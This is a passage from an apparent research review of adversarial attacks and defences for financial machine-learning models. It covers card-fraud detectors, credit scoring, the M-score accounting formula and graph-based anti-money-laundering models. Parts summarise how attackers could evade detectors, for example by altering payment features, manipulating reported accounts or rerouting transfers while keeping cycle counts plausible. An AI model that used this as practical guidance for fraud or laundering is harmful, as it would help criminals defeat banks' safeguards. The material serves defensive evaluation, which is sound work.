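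Recall also stayed at 56% when the researchers made the step larger. A logistic regression score depends on a weighted sum of the features, and a step of size $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction lowers that sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ are the weights. A large enough step should therefore let every fraud through, contrary to the researchers' suggestion that extreme changes may stop affecting the classification. The plateau probably came from how they set up the attack, so 56% may not be the worst case even on this artificial test.

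Many public datasets don't include the meaning of their features, so nobody can check whether a record altered by an attack is valid. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this for the 2013 card data and define no financial constraints for it. Experiments on such data can still show that a model is sensitive to small changes, or that one model is more sensitive than another, but they cannot provide a success rate for a bank's threat model, because some of the successful attacks may be impossible as real payments.

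The objection is much weaker for credit, where the Lending Club and German datasets have readable features. It also doesn't apply to a bank testing its own detector, because the bank has the original fields and can design attacks that set the amount, time and shop before calculating the other features. Researchers without such access can use simulated payments, which have readable features but invented fraud patterns.

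### Learning from refused payments

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues designed *FRAUD-RLA* for a thief who has stolen cards but no malware and no payment records to study. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program receives only what the thief knows about a card, which excludes data such as the cardholder's recent spending. It sets the features the thief controls and submits a payment, scoring 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't.

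This is much closer to real card fraud than an attack with thousands of free queries, because every query is an attempted fraud. The researchers tested the attack on simulated payments, against detectors that combined a learned model with a rule rejecting extreme values. The thief could not see or control any totals or averages for the customer or the terminal.

Across 4,000 attempts, the reinforcement learning attack got an average of 28% of payments past the random forest and 97% past the neural network. The two models had missed similar shares of ordinary fraud, 18% and 19% respectively. A simpler attack that imitated genuine payments did almost as well against the random forest, getting 26% past it, but got only 33% past the neural network. It also needed a sample of genuine payments to copy.

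If each refusal uses up one card, the thief would lose 2,880 cards to get 1,120 payments past the random forest, but only 120 cards to get 3,880 past the neural network. The neural network was weak from the start, accepting 80% of the first 300 attempts.

When Lunghi and colleagues let the thief set every feature, including the customer and terminal averages, the share of payments that passed the random forest rose from 28% to 75%. A test that ignores which features an attacker controls could therefore make a fairly resistant model look very weak.

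Results on the anonymised card data were worse for the bank. The researchers did not know what the features meant, so they chose at random which ones the thief could control. With a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, 64% of the thief's payments still passed the random forest. This test shows how the number of features out of the thief's reach affects evasion, but in a real system it also matters which features those are.

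Some conditions favoured the attacker. The detector never changed during the 4,000 attempts, and the thief learned the result of each payment immediately. The researchers also trained and tested on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. In practice, frauds are a much smaller share of payments and a detector has to limit its false alarms, so these percentages may not apply to real systems.

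### An accounting-fraud score that anyone can calculate

The M-score is a public formula that investors and regulators use to identify companies that may have manipulated their earnings. It is a weighted sum of eight ratios from a company's annual reports, and a score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The company writes the reports, knows the formula and can calculate its score as often as it likes, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model.

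Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, worked with accountants and a lawyer to model what a dishonest company could do. They used reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. The attack had to both raise earnings per share and lower the M-score while keeping the accounts in balance, so a false entry needed a matching change elsewhere and the totals had to be updated. The researchers limited how much any basic item could change to between 5% and 40%.

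The two goals conflict because inflating earnings usually raises the M-score. They also vary on very different scales, so a simple average lets one dominate. The researchers therefore replaced each change $\Delta$ with $\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\log(|\Delta|+1)$, which shrinks large values, and gave more weight to whichever goal was further behind. This attack met both goals in 49% of company-years with a 5% limit and 66% with a 20% limit. An attack aimed only at earnings met both in at most 13%.

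Those figures count any fall in the M-score as a success, even if the score stays above −1.78 and an investor would still be suspicious. A bank that screens corporate borrowers with the M-score would learn more from the number of companies whose scores fell below −1.78.

The researchers also report earnings increases of 100% to 200% in about half of cases. Their measure divides the change by the average size of the old and new figures, so it reaches its maximum of 200% whenever a loss becomes a profit, however small. The experiment also leaves out auditors, who at a real company might ask to see the inventory or the customer behind a sale.

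### Transfer to another model

An attack that transfers from a substitute needs only one query to the real model, so transfer rates matter most where queries are expensive.

*Foe for Fraud* reports the highest transfer rate. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past the logistic regression, 34 (94%) also got past a random forest. But the logistic regression had originally caught about 90 frauds in the test data, so the attack got only about 38% of those past both models. Fok and colleagues also trained both models on the same payments, so a thief would need the bank's data, or something very like it, to have the same advantage.

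Transfer was much weaker in the M-score experiment. Raff and colleagues checked their altered reports against the S-score, another published formula, which the attack had not targeted. The S-score improved in 53–56% of company-years, only slightly better than chance. When they targeted it too, the share rose to 88–93%. A second fraud score may therefore help a lender, but less if companies know which one the lender uses.

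Cartella and colleagues ran the most realistic transfer test, on a fraud-detection system in live use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%.

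The 13.6% success rate is far below the 100% the same team achieved on the German loan data, where the attacks could query the target model directly. The two tests used different data and different models, so using a substitute model may not explain the whole gap. The researchers kept the details of the live system confidential, so others cannot check which fields they changed or what each attempt would have cost a criminal. Even at 13.6%, a criminal could profit if each success brought in more than the cost of about six failures.

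## Experiments on defending fraud and credit models

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. FraudBench, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues released in August 2026, shows how large this effect can be on financial data. It covers four public datasets: Lending Club loans, the 2013 European card payments, real online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, and simulated card payments from Sparkov. The benchmark tests a small neural network, XGBoost (a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees), and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two models and a logistic regression.

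### How the rules of a test change its result

Zeng and colleagues run each attack under three protocols. The unconstrained protocol lets the attack change any feature, even if the record becomes invalid. The filtering protocol runs the same attack, then discards invalid records. The constraint-aware protocol repairs each record during the attack, and in its strictest version also freezes the features an attacker does not control.

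The main test attacks the neural network with CAPGD, changing each numerical feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and limited to the attacker's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
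| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Filtering the records alone would give a lender false confidence in its model. The model's PR-AUC under attack would be 0.306, almost the same as the 0.308 it scores without an attack, but only because the attack kept producing loans whose instalments did not match their terms. When the attack recomputed the instalment at each step, it succeeded against the same model thousands of times.

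Limiting which fields the attacker could change had opposite effects on the two real datasets. A Lending Club borrower controls the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, and the model relies heavily on such fields. The limits even increased the number of valid attacks on this dataset. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the limits, but about a quarter of the altered records were invalid when there were no limits. Freezing the credit bureau's fields probably prevented errors such as a borrower having more open accounts than total accounts.

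Zeng and colleagues explain that most of the useful information in IEEE-CIS is in fields that the payer cannot change, so the limits removed nearly all the successful attacks. The small step size may also have helped the defender. The data store a category such as card type as several columns, with a 1 for the actual type and 0 for the others. A change of at most 0.1 leaves at least 0.9 in the original column, and the repair step picks the largest value, so it always restores the original type. The attacker in this test therefore could not switch card types, which a thief with several stolen cards could do easily.

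Results for trees are less certain because CAPGD needs a gradient, which trees don't provide. Zeng and colleagues instead used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that move the score in the intended direction. On the 2013 card data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions. A random ranking would also score about 0.002, so XGBoost's high score under Square Attack reflected a weak attack rather than a robust model.

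### Three defences in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training, clipping and the ensemble. Clipping replaces any number more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that threshold. The table gives PR-AUC. The attack stays within the constraints and the attacker's limits, except on the anonymised 2013 card data.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
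|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| 2013 card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

A fifth of the Lending Club loans went bad, so a random ranking would score about 0.20. The undefended model scored 0.105, close to the lowest possible score, which means it ranked nearly all the bad loans as safer than the good ones, an error that adversarial training corrected.

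Clipping did not reliably help. The attack moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation, so few altered values exceed the clipping limit. But genuine frauds often contain extreme values, and clipping may have removed some of the information the model needed to detect them.

The ensemble did very badly on the three constrained datasets, but it isn't clear why. The researchers list the constraint-aware protocol only for CAPGD, which cannot follow a gradient through the ensemble's trees. They also include the ensemble to compare models, not to defend the neural network. The ensemble's good result on the 2013 data means little, because the test used a fifth of a 10% sample of the dataset, which left about ten frauds.

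On Lending Club, the adversarially trained model scored 0.316 under attack, while the undefended model scored 0.308 without one. This does not show that the defence improved the model, because the difference is small, each figure averages only three runs, and the comparison omits the defended model's score on unaltered loans. The researchers also trained and tested the defended model on the same attack at the same strength. They set no monetary budget for the attacker, so the results do not show whether the successful attacks would have been worth their cost.

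### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures its error on a record $x$ whose true outcome is $y$. The set $A(x)$ contains every record the attacker could make from $x$. Training alternates between the inner part, which finds the altered record with the largest error, and the outer part, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

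Developers cannot search all of $A(x)$ for every training record, so they use a fast attack instead. The model learns to withstand the inputs that attack finds, which may differ from those a real applicant would submit. In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to loan grades. They believed theirs was the first study of attacks and defences for deep learning in financial services, but it did not establish how well such a model would withstand a different attack.

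In September 2026, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues tested this directly in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and altered only fields that they thought an applicant could influence, such as income and credit-card debt. Their attacks included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single fixed-size step along the gradient; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision; and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random fields to their lowest or highest values. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that their transformer caught.

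| Training | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| FGSM | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 72.5 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 70.3 |
| Mixture of attacks | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

After FGSM training, the model caught far more of the altered bad loans than the unaltered ones, even though the attack was meant to disguise them. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model partly learns to recognise the fixed shift that FGSM adds. The attack also seems to have altered only bad loans, because each model classified the same share of good loans correctly in the unaltered and FGSM tests. If so, the model could identify bad loans just by detecting the alteration. A real applicant who inflates their income by some other amount would not produce the same shift, so the 94.4% is probably far too optimistic.

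FGSM training helped somewhat against DeepFool but not against salt-and-pepper noise, where recall fell from 73.9% to 66.4%. Most of that fall came from the model becoming more lenient overall. Its ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, fell only from 0.864 to 0.858. Training on the mixture gave the most balanced results, but the mixture included every attack in the test, so these results do not show how the model would perform against a new one. The researchers found the same general pattern on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender.

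After FGSM training, accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, these figures imply that the model approved roughly 920 more bad loans and refused roughly 2,300 fewer good ones. A lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan would be worse off despite the higher accuracy, unless it also adjusted its approval cut-off.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, December 2025) reports less encouraging results. The paper discusses both credit and fraud, but its main results cover one neural network and a credit dataset it does not name, so they deserve little weight. An attack cut ROC-AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and adversarial training raised the score under attack only to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss. Adversarial training did more for calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities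 match actual default rates. It reduced the average calibration error under attack from about 0.08 to 0.03, which matters to a lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates.

### TabularBench and the cost in false alarms

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including Lending Club. It used CAA, the two-stage attack that combines CAPGD with MOEVA, and counted an attack as successful only if the altered record was valid. The table gives the percentage of bad Lending Club loans that each network caught.

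| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training greatly improved two of the networks and badly degraded two others. A lender could not have predicted this from the attack-free results, because all five networks started with similar recall.

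Recall alone can also make a defence look too good, since a model that rejects every application catches every bad loan. One version of TabNet rejected every application after adversarial training with added synthetic data. A lender should therefore check how many good loans the defended model refuses. Based on the precision and recall that Simonetto and colleagues report, TabTransformer wrongly flagged about 38% of good loans before adversarial training and 45% after it. RLN had a similar gain in robustness, but its false alarm rate rose only from about 37% to 39%. RLN looks like the better choice, even though TabTransformer caught more bad loans under attack.

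Overall accuracy would again have misled the lender. STG's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.8% after adversarial training because it approved almost everyone. Its ROC-AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so the network could still rank loans reasonably well. A different cut-off might have restored much of its recall, but the lender would have to attack the model again at that cut-off before relying on it.

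Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic training records. The simplest method, Cutmix, takes two records from the same class and combines half the features from each. It often worked as well as more complex generators, but no method was best for every network and dataset. In loan data, a combined record could pair one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment, so lenders should check synthetic records against their own constraints.

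The ordinary TabularBench networks have a ROC-AUC of about 0.71 to 0.72 on Lending Club data, while Niewzwaag and colleagues report 0.905 for the transformer in their peer-to-peer study, which used a different version of the data. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions accidentally include information about whether the borrower repaid. This could explain the gap. There may be another cause, but the gap is large enough that a lender should not expect to match the peer-to-peer figures.

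### Rejecting inconsistent records

Feasibility constraints can also work as a defence. A lender can recompute the instalment on each application and set aside those where it doesn't match the stated figure. Simonetto and colleagues describe a system that quarantines invalid inputs in this way. They also note that the institution may add features unknown to the attacker, which create more relationships that an altered record could break.

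FraudBench's filtering protocol, in effect, tests such a check. On Lending Club, it stopped nearly all the attacks that ignored the rules but not those that followed them. The check needs few resources, but an applicant who changes the requested loan amount on a web form will pass it automatically, because the lender's software computes the matching instalment.

A lender would do better to add constraints that tie a stated value to something the applicant does not control. For example, it could compare stated income with payroll deposits in a bank account. An applicant who misstated their income would then also have to fake matching deposits, which makes the attack harder. These constraints do not require changing the model, so they work equally well with neural networks and gradient-boosted trees.

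### Cost-aware training

Most of these experiments limit an attack by the size of the numerical change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) instead limit it by financial cost in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They give each change a cost, such as the price of using another type of payment card, and add up the costs. An attacker with a fixed budget can make any combination of changes they can afford, while one seeking a profit also considers how much a successful fraud would earn.

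To defend against the second kind of attacker, Kireev and colleagues give each training record its own budget:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(0,\;g(x)-\tau\big).$$

The gain from a successful fraud is $g(x)$, and $\tau$ is the smallest profit that would interest the attacker. If $\tau$ is \$500, a \$2,000 payment has a training budget of \$1,500, and training includes no attacked copies of a \$200 payment. The model therefore gives up less accuracy to protect payments that aren't worth attacking.

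The tests used IEEE-CIS payments and loan applications from the lender Home Credit. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type. Without a defence, nearly every attack on TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of about \$125. FraudBench's attacks used small numerical steps, whereas a budget in money let the attacker here switch categories, the kind of change a fraudster could buy.

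Training with profit-based budgets made the models more robust to both kinds of attacker. Training with one fixed budget for every record did little against profit-seeking attackers on the Home Credit data, and at some settings it increased their profit. Fixed-budget training also worked only when the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. Banks that are unsure what motivates an attacker should therefore prefer profit-based budgets.

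Kireev and colleagues also measured a simpler defence, which is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. This makes evasion impossible within the threat model, but it cut accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on Home Credit, where random guessing would score about 50%. Every bank should calculate its own model's accuracy without these features, because any more complicated defence has to beat it. On IEEE-CIS, training against a fixed budget of \$30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was better.

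The method has two main limits. The researchers treated the features as independent, so they did not test linked fields such as a loan's amount and instalment. The training also relies on a gradient, so it cannot be used on gradient-boosted trees.

### Defences for gradient-boosted trees

A tree's score changes only when an input crosses one of the tree's splits, so there is no gradient to follow. Researchers have therefore either changed how they choose the splits or trained on adversarial records found by a gradient-free search.

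If a decision tree splits payments at \$100 and an attacker can change an amount by up to \$10, a fraud of between \$90 and \$110 can end up on whichever side looks safer. Ordinary training doesn't account for this. Robust training compares possible splits by assuming the worst case for frauds within \$10 of each one, so it might choose \$150 instead if few frauds are close to that amount. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general training method based on worst-case attacks and applied it to large boosted-tree systems such as XGBoost.

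Later methods use more detailed threat models. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) builds each tree to minimise the error that a specified attacker could cause. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) adds the attacker's cost of changing each feature. Its method made boosted trees 1.25 times and random forests 1.7 times as robust as the best earlier method did, but the tests covered general benchmarks and Twitter spam, not financial records.

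*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compares several of these methods on the IEEE-CIS fraud data and other datasets. Two kinds of robust random forest, including GROOT, were consistently harder to attack than ordinary forests and still trained quickly. Treant's forests repeatedly ran out of time on the fraud data, and two other methods did poorly there despite working fairly well on a small dataset of radar signals. However, the comparison uses accuracy, which is a weak measure when fraud is rare.

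The most useful evidence for a card issuer comes from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) trained gradient-boosted trees on real online card payments. The dataset contained about 34 million payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and around 250 features designed for a production system.

Melo and colleagues' attacks changed only details a fraudster might control, such as the amount, time, location or card, and then updated the features that depended on those details. If a card's payments over the past hour total \$1,200 and the fraudster cuts the latest one from \$100 to \$50, the total becomes \$1,150. Changing the time is harder to model because different earlier payments then fall within the hour. Recomputing those features exactly would have been too slow, so they estimated them and discarded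 the ones they could not estimate well. This did not significantly weaken the original detector.

Fraud experts helped set a cost for each change on a scale from 0 to 100. Faking a location was rated 4, changing the amount was rated up to 26, and switching to a completely new card was rated 49. The training program attacked 5% of the frauds, added trees trained on the altered records, and then repeated the attack on the updated model.

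Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it little better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. Melo and colleagues measured performance only where the detector flags at most 1% of genuine payments, so this reduction means more missed fraud rather than many more declined customers.

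Training on stronger attacks did not always produce a better defence. A model trained without card changes withstood small attacks better than models trained on the full range. A bank therefore needs to decide which attacks it expects before training, and Feedzai's costs are only illustrative. The tests also used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a new type of fraud.

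Banks can also use Square Attack to generate training records for tree-based models. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested this with XGBoost on cybersecurity data, adding altered records equal to a quarter of the original training set. Accuracy on unaltered data fell by 0.001. But the retrained model became slightly more vulnerable to another attack, and the same method made a random forest less robust to medium-sized changes. The loss of accuracy may not be as small on card fraud data.

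Banks that replace their trees with pretrained tabular models can also try a defence that needs no retraining. These models read a set of labelled examples each time they make predictions. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that gradually replacing those examples with attacked ones made the models more robust on several benchmarks. The same paper shows that attackers can use such models to create altered records that also fool random forests and XGBoost, so wider use of these models may make trees easier to attack.

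### Fairness between groups

The effect of these defences on fairness is still largely unmeasured. Baviskar states that attacks widened the gaps in error rates between sensitive groups, but gives no figures and does not say whether adversarial training narrowed them.

A defence could plausibly make lending less fair. Kireev and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a model rely less on features that an attacker can change. A lending model could then give less weight to stated income and more to credit bureau records. Honest applicants with short credit histories might find it harder to borrow as a result. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve estimate that about 11% of US adults have no credit record or no score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected.

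A lender can check for this before adopting a defence. It should set the original and defended models to approve the same share of applicants, then compare how often each model refuses borrowers in each group who would have repaid.

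## Experiments on money-laundering detection in transaction networks

The experiments on fraud and credit models changed the fields of individual records. A launderer can also change who pays whom, which can alter a transfer's score if the bank's model also considers the surrounding accounts. Researchers have only recently begun to test such models against deliberately rerouted payments, and the most direct evidence comes from simulated data.

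### How a graph model scores a transfer

A graph represents accounts as nodes and transfers as links. Suppose account B receives €9,000 from A and sends €8,900 to C an hour later. Either transfer could be an ordinary payment, but together they suggest that B is only passing money on. A graph neural network can use this pattern because it combines information from neighbouring accounts before scoring a transfer.

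The network starts with a list of numbers for each account and each transfer. In every round, it updates an account's numbers using the transfers that the account received:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v+\sum_{e:\,u\to v}\max(0,\;h_u+z_e)\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ describes the receiving account, $h_u$ the sending account and $z_e$ the transfer. MLP is a small neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a learned weight. The model runs a similar calculation from receivers back to senders, then updates each transfer's numbers using the accounts at both ends. After two rounds, the numbers for the transfer from A to B also reflect B's payment to C, and a final layer converts them into a score.

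This formula is a simplified version of Multi-GIN, the main model that *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) tested. The sum runs over transfers rather than senders, so ten payments of €900 from A count ten times. A multigraph keeps each payment as its own link, whereas an ordinary graph allows only one link from A to B, so a bank would have to merge the payments and lose their separate amounts and times. In the paper's laundering data, more than half of the account pairs with any payments had several, and those pairs accounted for over 91% of all transactions.

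The data come from a simulator built at IBM. One version, HI-Small, contains 5,078,345 transfers over 18 days, of which 5,177 (0.10%) are illicit. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a PR-AUC of 0.649 for a graph network on this data, compared with 0.385 for XGBoost. The graph network passes information in both directions and numbers the payments at each account. A network of similar size without these additions scored 0.342, but it used a different training objective, which may explain part of the gap.

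Results like these give banks a reason to adopt graph models. But launderers can evade these models in a new way, by changing one transfer to alter the score of another.

### Rerouting transfers to mislead the model

In October 2026, Heijmans and colleagues published what they present as the first framework for attacking and defending multigraph networks. Their attacker changes the recipients of some transfers but not the sender, amount or time. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also knows the whole network and the true labels.

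Each transfer has only one receiver, so the attack cannot use a gradient to change the receiver in small steps. Instead, it temporarily divides a transfer among several receivers. For transfer $j$, $p_j$ is the probability of rerouting it, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that account $i$ becomes the new receiver if it is rerouted. During the search, the original receiver has a weight of $1-p_j$ and each alternative has a weight of $p_jQ_{ji}$. A payment to B might therefore count as 70% to B, 20% to C and 10% to D. The attack adjusts these weights to increase the detector's errors, while keeping the sum of all $p_j$ within a budget. It then uses the probabilities to draw several complete networks, each with one receiver per transfer, and keeps the one that harms the detector most.

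The first tests used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The model had to identify which of 11 patterns each account belonged to. The patterns included cycles, in which money returns to its starting point, and scatter-gather, in which an account sends money through several others to a single destination.

When the attack rewired 10% of the links, average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. With adversarial training, it fell only to about 88%, and performance on unaltered networks barely dropped. Training against an attack on 0.5% of the links provided most of this benefit.

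The damage varied widely between patterns. PR-AUC for cycles of five or six transfers fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while scatter-gather was much less affected. Some of the apparent errors on cycles may be correct, because rerouting one transfer breaks a cycle but predictions are still scored against the original labels.

#### Keeping short cycles plausible

Rerouting can leave traces that a bank might notice, such as a sudden change in the number of cycles. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the number of cycles with two transfers (A pays B and B pays A) or three (A pays B, B pays C and C pays A). Both resemble common laundering schemes and are easy to count exactly.

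Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if account $i$ has paid account $j$ at least once, and 0 otherwise. The number of cycles of length $c$ is then

$$N_c=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(A^c)}{c}, \qquad c=2,3,$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. These entries count the routes that return to their starting account, and dividing by $c$ avoids counting the same cycle once for each account in it. The penalty grows with the square of the change in each count.

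A small penalty brought the cycle counts much closer to the originals and hardly weakened the attack. The undefended model's PR-AUC was 80.4% under attack with the penalty and 79.5% without it. A bank that monitored only these two cycle counts could therefore miss a damaging attack, though other statistics might reveal it.

Heijmans and colleagues did not use the cycle penalty in their tests on the IBM data, so those results don't show whether counting cycles would expose the rerouting. The strongest attack on HI-Small changed about 800 of the roughly 860,000 transfers in the test period. Such a small change might not be noticeable in a count over the whole network, so a bank may do better to examine cycles around individual accounts.

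### Results on simulated laundering

On the IBM data, the attacker can reroute only illicit transfers, and only to other criminal accounts. The researchers define a criminal account as one that sends or receives at least one illicit transfer in the data. The HI-Small test contained 1,611 illicit transfers and 6,357 criminal accounts. A second dataset, LI-Small, had about half the rate of illicit transfers.

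The attack reduced Multi-GIN's PR-AUC by up to one fifth in relative terms, so a PR-AUC of 0.60 would fall to 0.48 at worst. The drop stayed under 5% when the attacker rerouted at most 5% of the illicit transfers, or about 80 on HI-Small. Even a launderer with full knowledge of the model would therefore have to change many transfers to do much damage.

The table compares these results with tests on another multigraph network, Multi-PNA, and with a test that let the attacker reroute anyone's transfers.

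| Model and data | Transfers the attacker could reroute | Relative drop, learned attack | Relative drop, random rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-GIN, HI-Small and LI-Small | Up to 50% of illicit transfers | Up to about 20% | Much smaller |
| Multi-PNA, HI-Small | 50% of illicit transfers | About 3% | About 2% |
| Multi-PNA, LI-Small | 50% of illicit transfers | About 24% | About 4% |
| Multi-GIN, four IBM datasets | 10% of all transfers | 39–70% | 19–64% |

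The last test greatly exaggerates the threat, because a launderer cannot redirect honest customers' payments. On HI-Small, 10% of all transfers is more than 50 times the number of illicit transfers, and even random changes on that scale do serious damage. The Multi-PNA results also show that one success rate cannot describe multigraph networks in general.

Adversarial training worked well when the attacker was held to realistic limits. After Multi-GIN was trained against attacks that rerouted 20% of the illicit transfers, rerouting half of them reduced its performance only slightly more than random rerouting reduced the undefended model's. PR-AUC on unaltered data changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Training against the unrealistic attacker lowered it by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two datasets the defended model did worse than the undefended one unless the attack rerouted more than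 2% of all transfers.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers trained and tested it with the same attack method. A launderer who opened new accounts or changed the amounts might still get past the defended model. The researchers also trained only one model for each dataset and setting and repeated only the attack, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on chance. They report PR-AUC rather than recall at an alert threshold.

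### What a launderer could do in practice

Real launderers cannot see the bank's model or most other customers' transfers, and they learn little from each payment, even if some know particular alert thresholds. Random rerouting is closer to what an uninformed launderer could achieve, but even that test used the bank's model to choose the most damaging of 50 random attempts, which a launderer without access to the model could not do.

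The simulated attacker also has abilities a real gang would lack. It can use any criminal account, as if all launderers belonged to one organisation, and it does not have to check that accounts hold enough money for their payments. If A sends €9,000 to D instead of B, B might be unable to send €8,900 to C, but the attack leaves that payment in place. A bank running its own test should add account balances to the feasibility constraints and penalise the attacker for each extra account it uses.

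In other ways, the attacker is too limited, because it can only change the receivers of existing transfers, while launderers can split payments, delay them and recruit new account holders. Heijmans and colleagues suggest that future work test attacks that change amounts and times or add new accounts.

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, test MonTi, an attack that creates a group of fake nodes and links them to a fraud gang's existing nodes so that the detector misses the gang. The attacker cannot see the detector but knows the network and some of the labels, and uses these to train a substitute model. The nodes in these tests are news articles, online reviews and medical insurance claims rather than bank accounts.

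The table gives the percentage of targeted frauds that three specialised detectors missed before and after the attack.

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Fake reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical insurance fraud | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The insurance data are the closest to finance, and the attack was much weaker there. Even there, a general-purpose graph network missed 99.5% of frauds when the attacker's substitute model was of the same type. A bank should therefore be cautious about using a standard graph network without testing it.

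Choi and colleagues also found that larger gangs were harder to catch. For the largest gangs in the fake-news data, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 55.0% to 98.7%, while for the smallest it rose only from 48.0% to 58.7%. But the attack could add only one fake node for the smallest gangs and more for larger ones, so size alone may not explain the difference. The researchers suggest defences that look for suspicious groups rather than individual nodes, but did not test any.

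### Weak baselines in the Bitcoin data

An outsider could more easily build a substitute for a Bitcoin detector, because anyone can read the Bitcoin ledger. Researchers often use a dataset of about 204,000 Bitcoin transactions that the blockchain analytics company Elliptic released in 2019. The dataset is a graph in which each node is a transaction and each link is a flow of money between transactions. The company's own account, *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024), reports that about 2% of the transactions are labelled illicit and 21% licit, with the rest unlabelled.

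*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used 658 small graphs of Bitcoin transactions to test backdoor poisoning meant to make a detector accept illicit transactions. It predates work by Choi and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first study of weaknesses in graph-based fraud detectors. The 2020 study does not show how well a detector would withstand rerouted payments.

Two other studies use similar terms but measure something other than resistance to attack. Li and Laux (2026), in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*, measure "fragility" by removing the riskiest intermediaries from chains of Bitcoin payments and counting how many chains break. This tests the criminals' network rather than the detector. A launderer might keep an intermediary off the removal list by lowering its risk score, but the experiment does not include such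 attacks. Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues (2025), in *Amatriciana*, call their detector for simulated bank transfers "robust", but their evidence is fewer false alarms and better detection.

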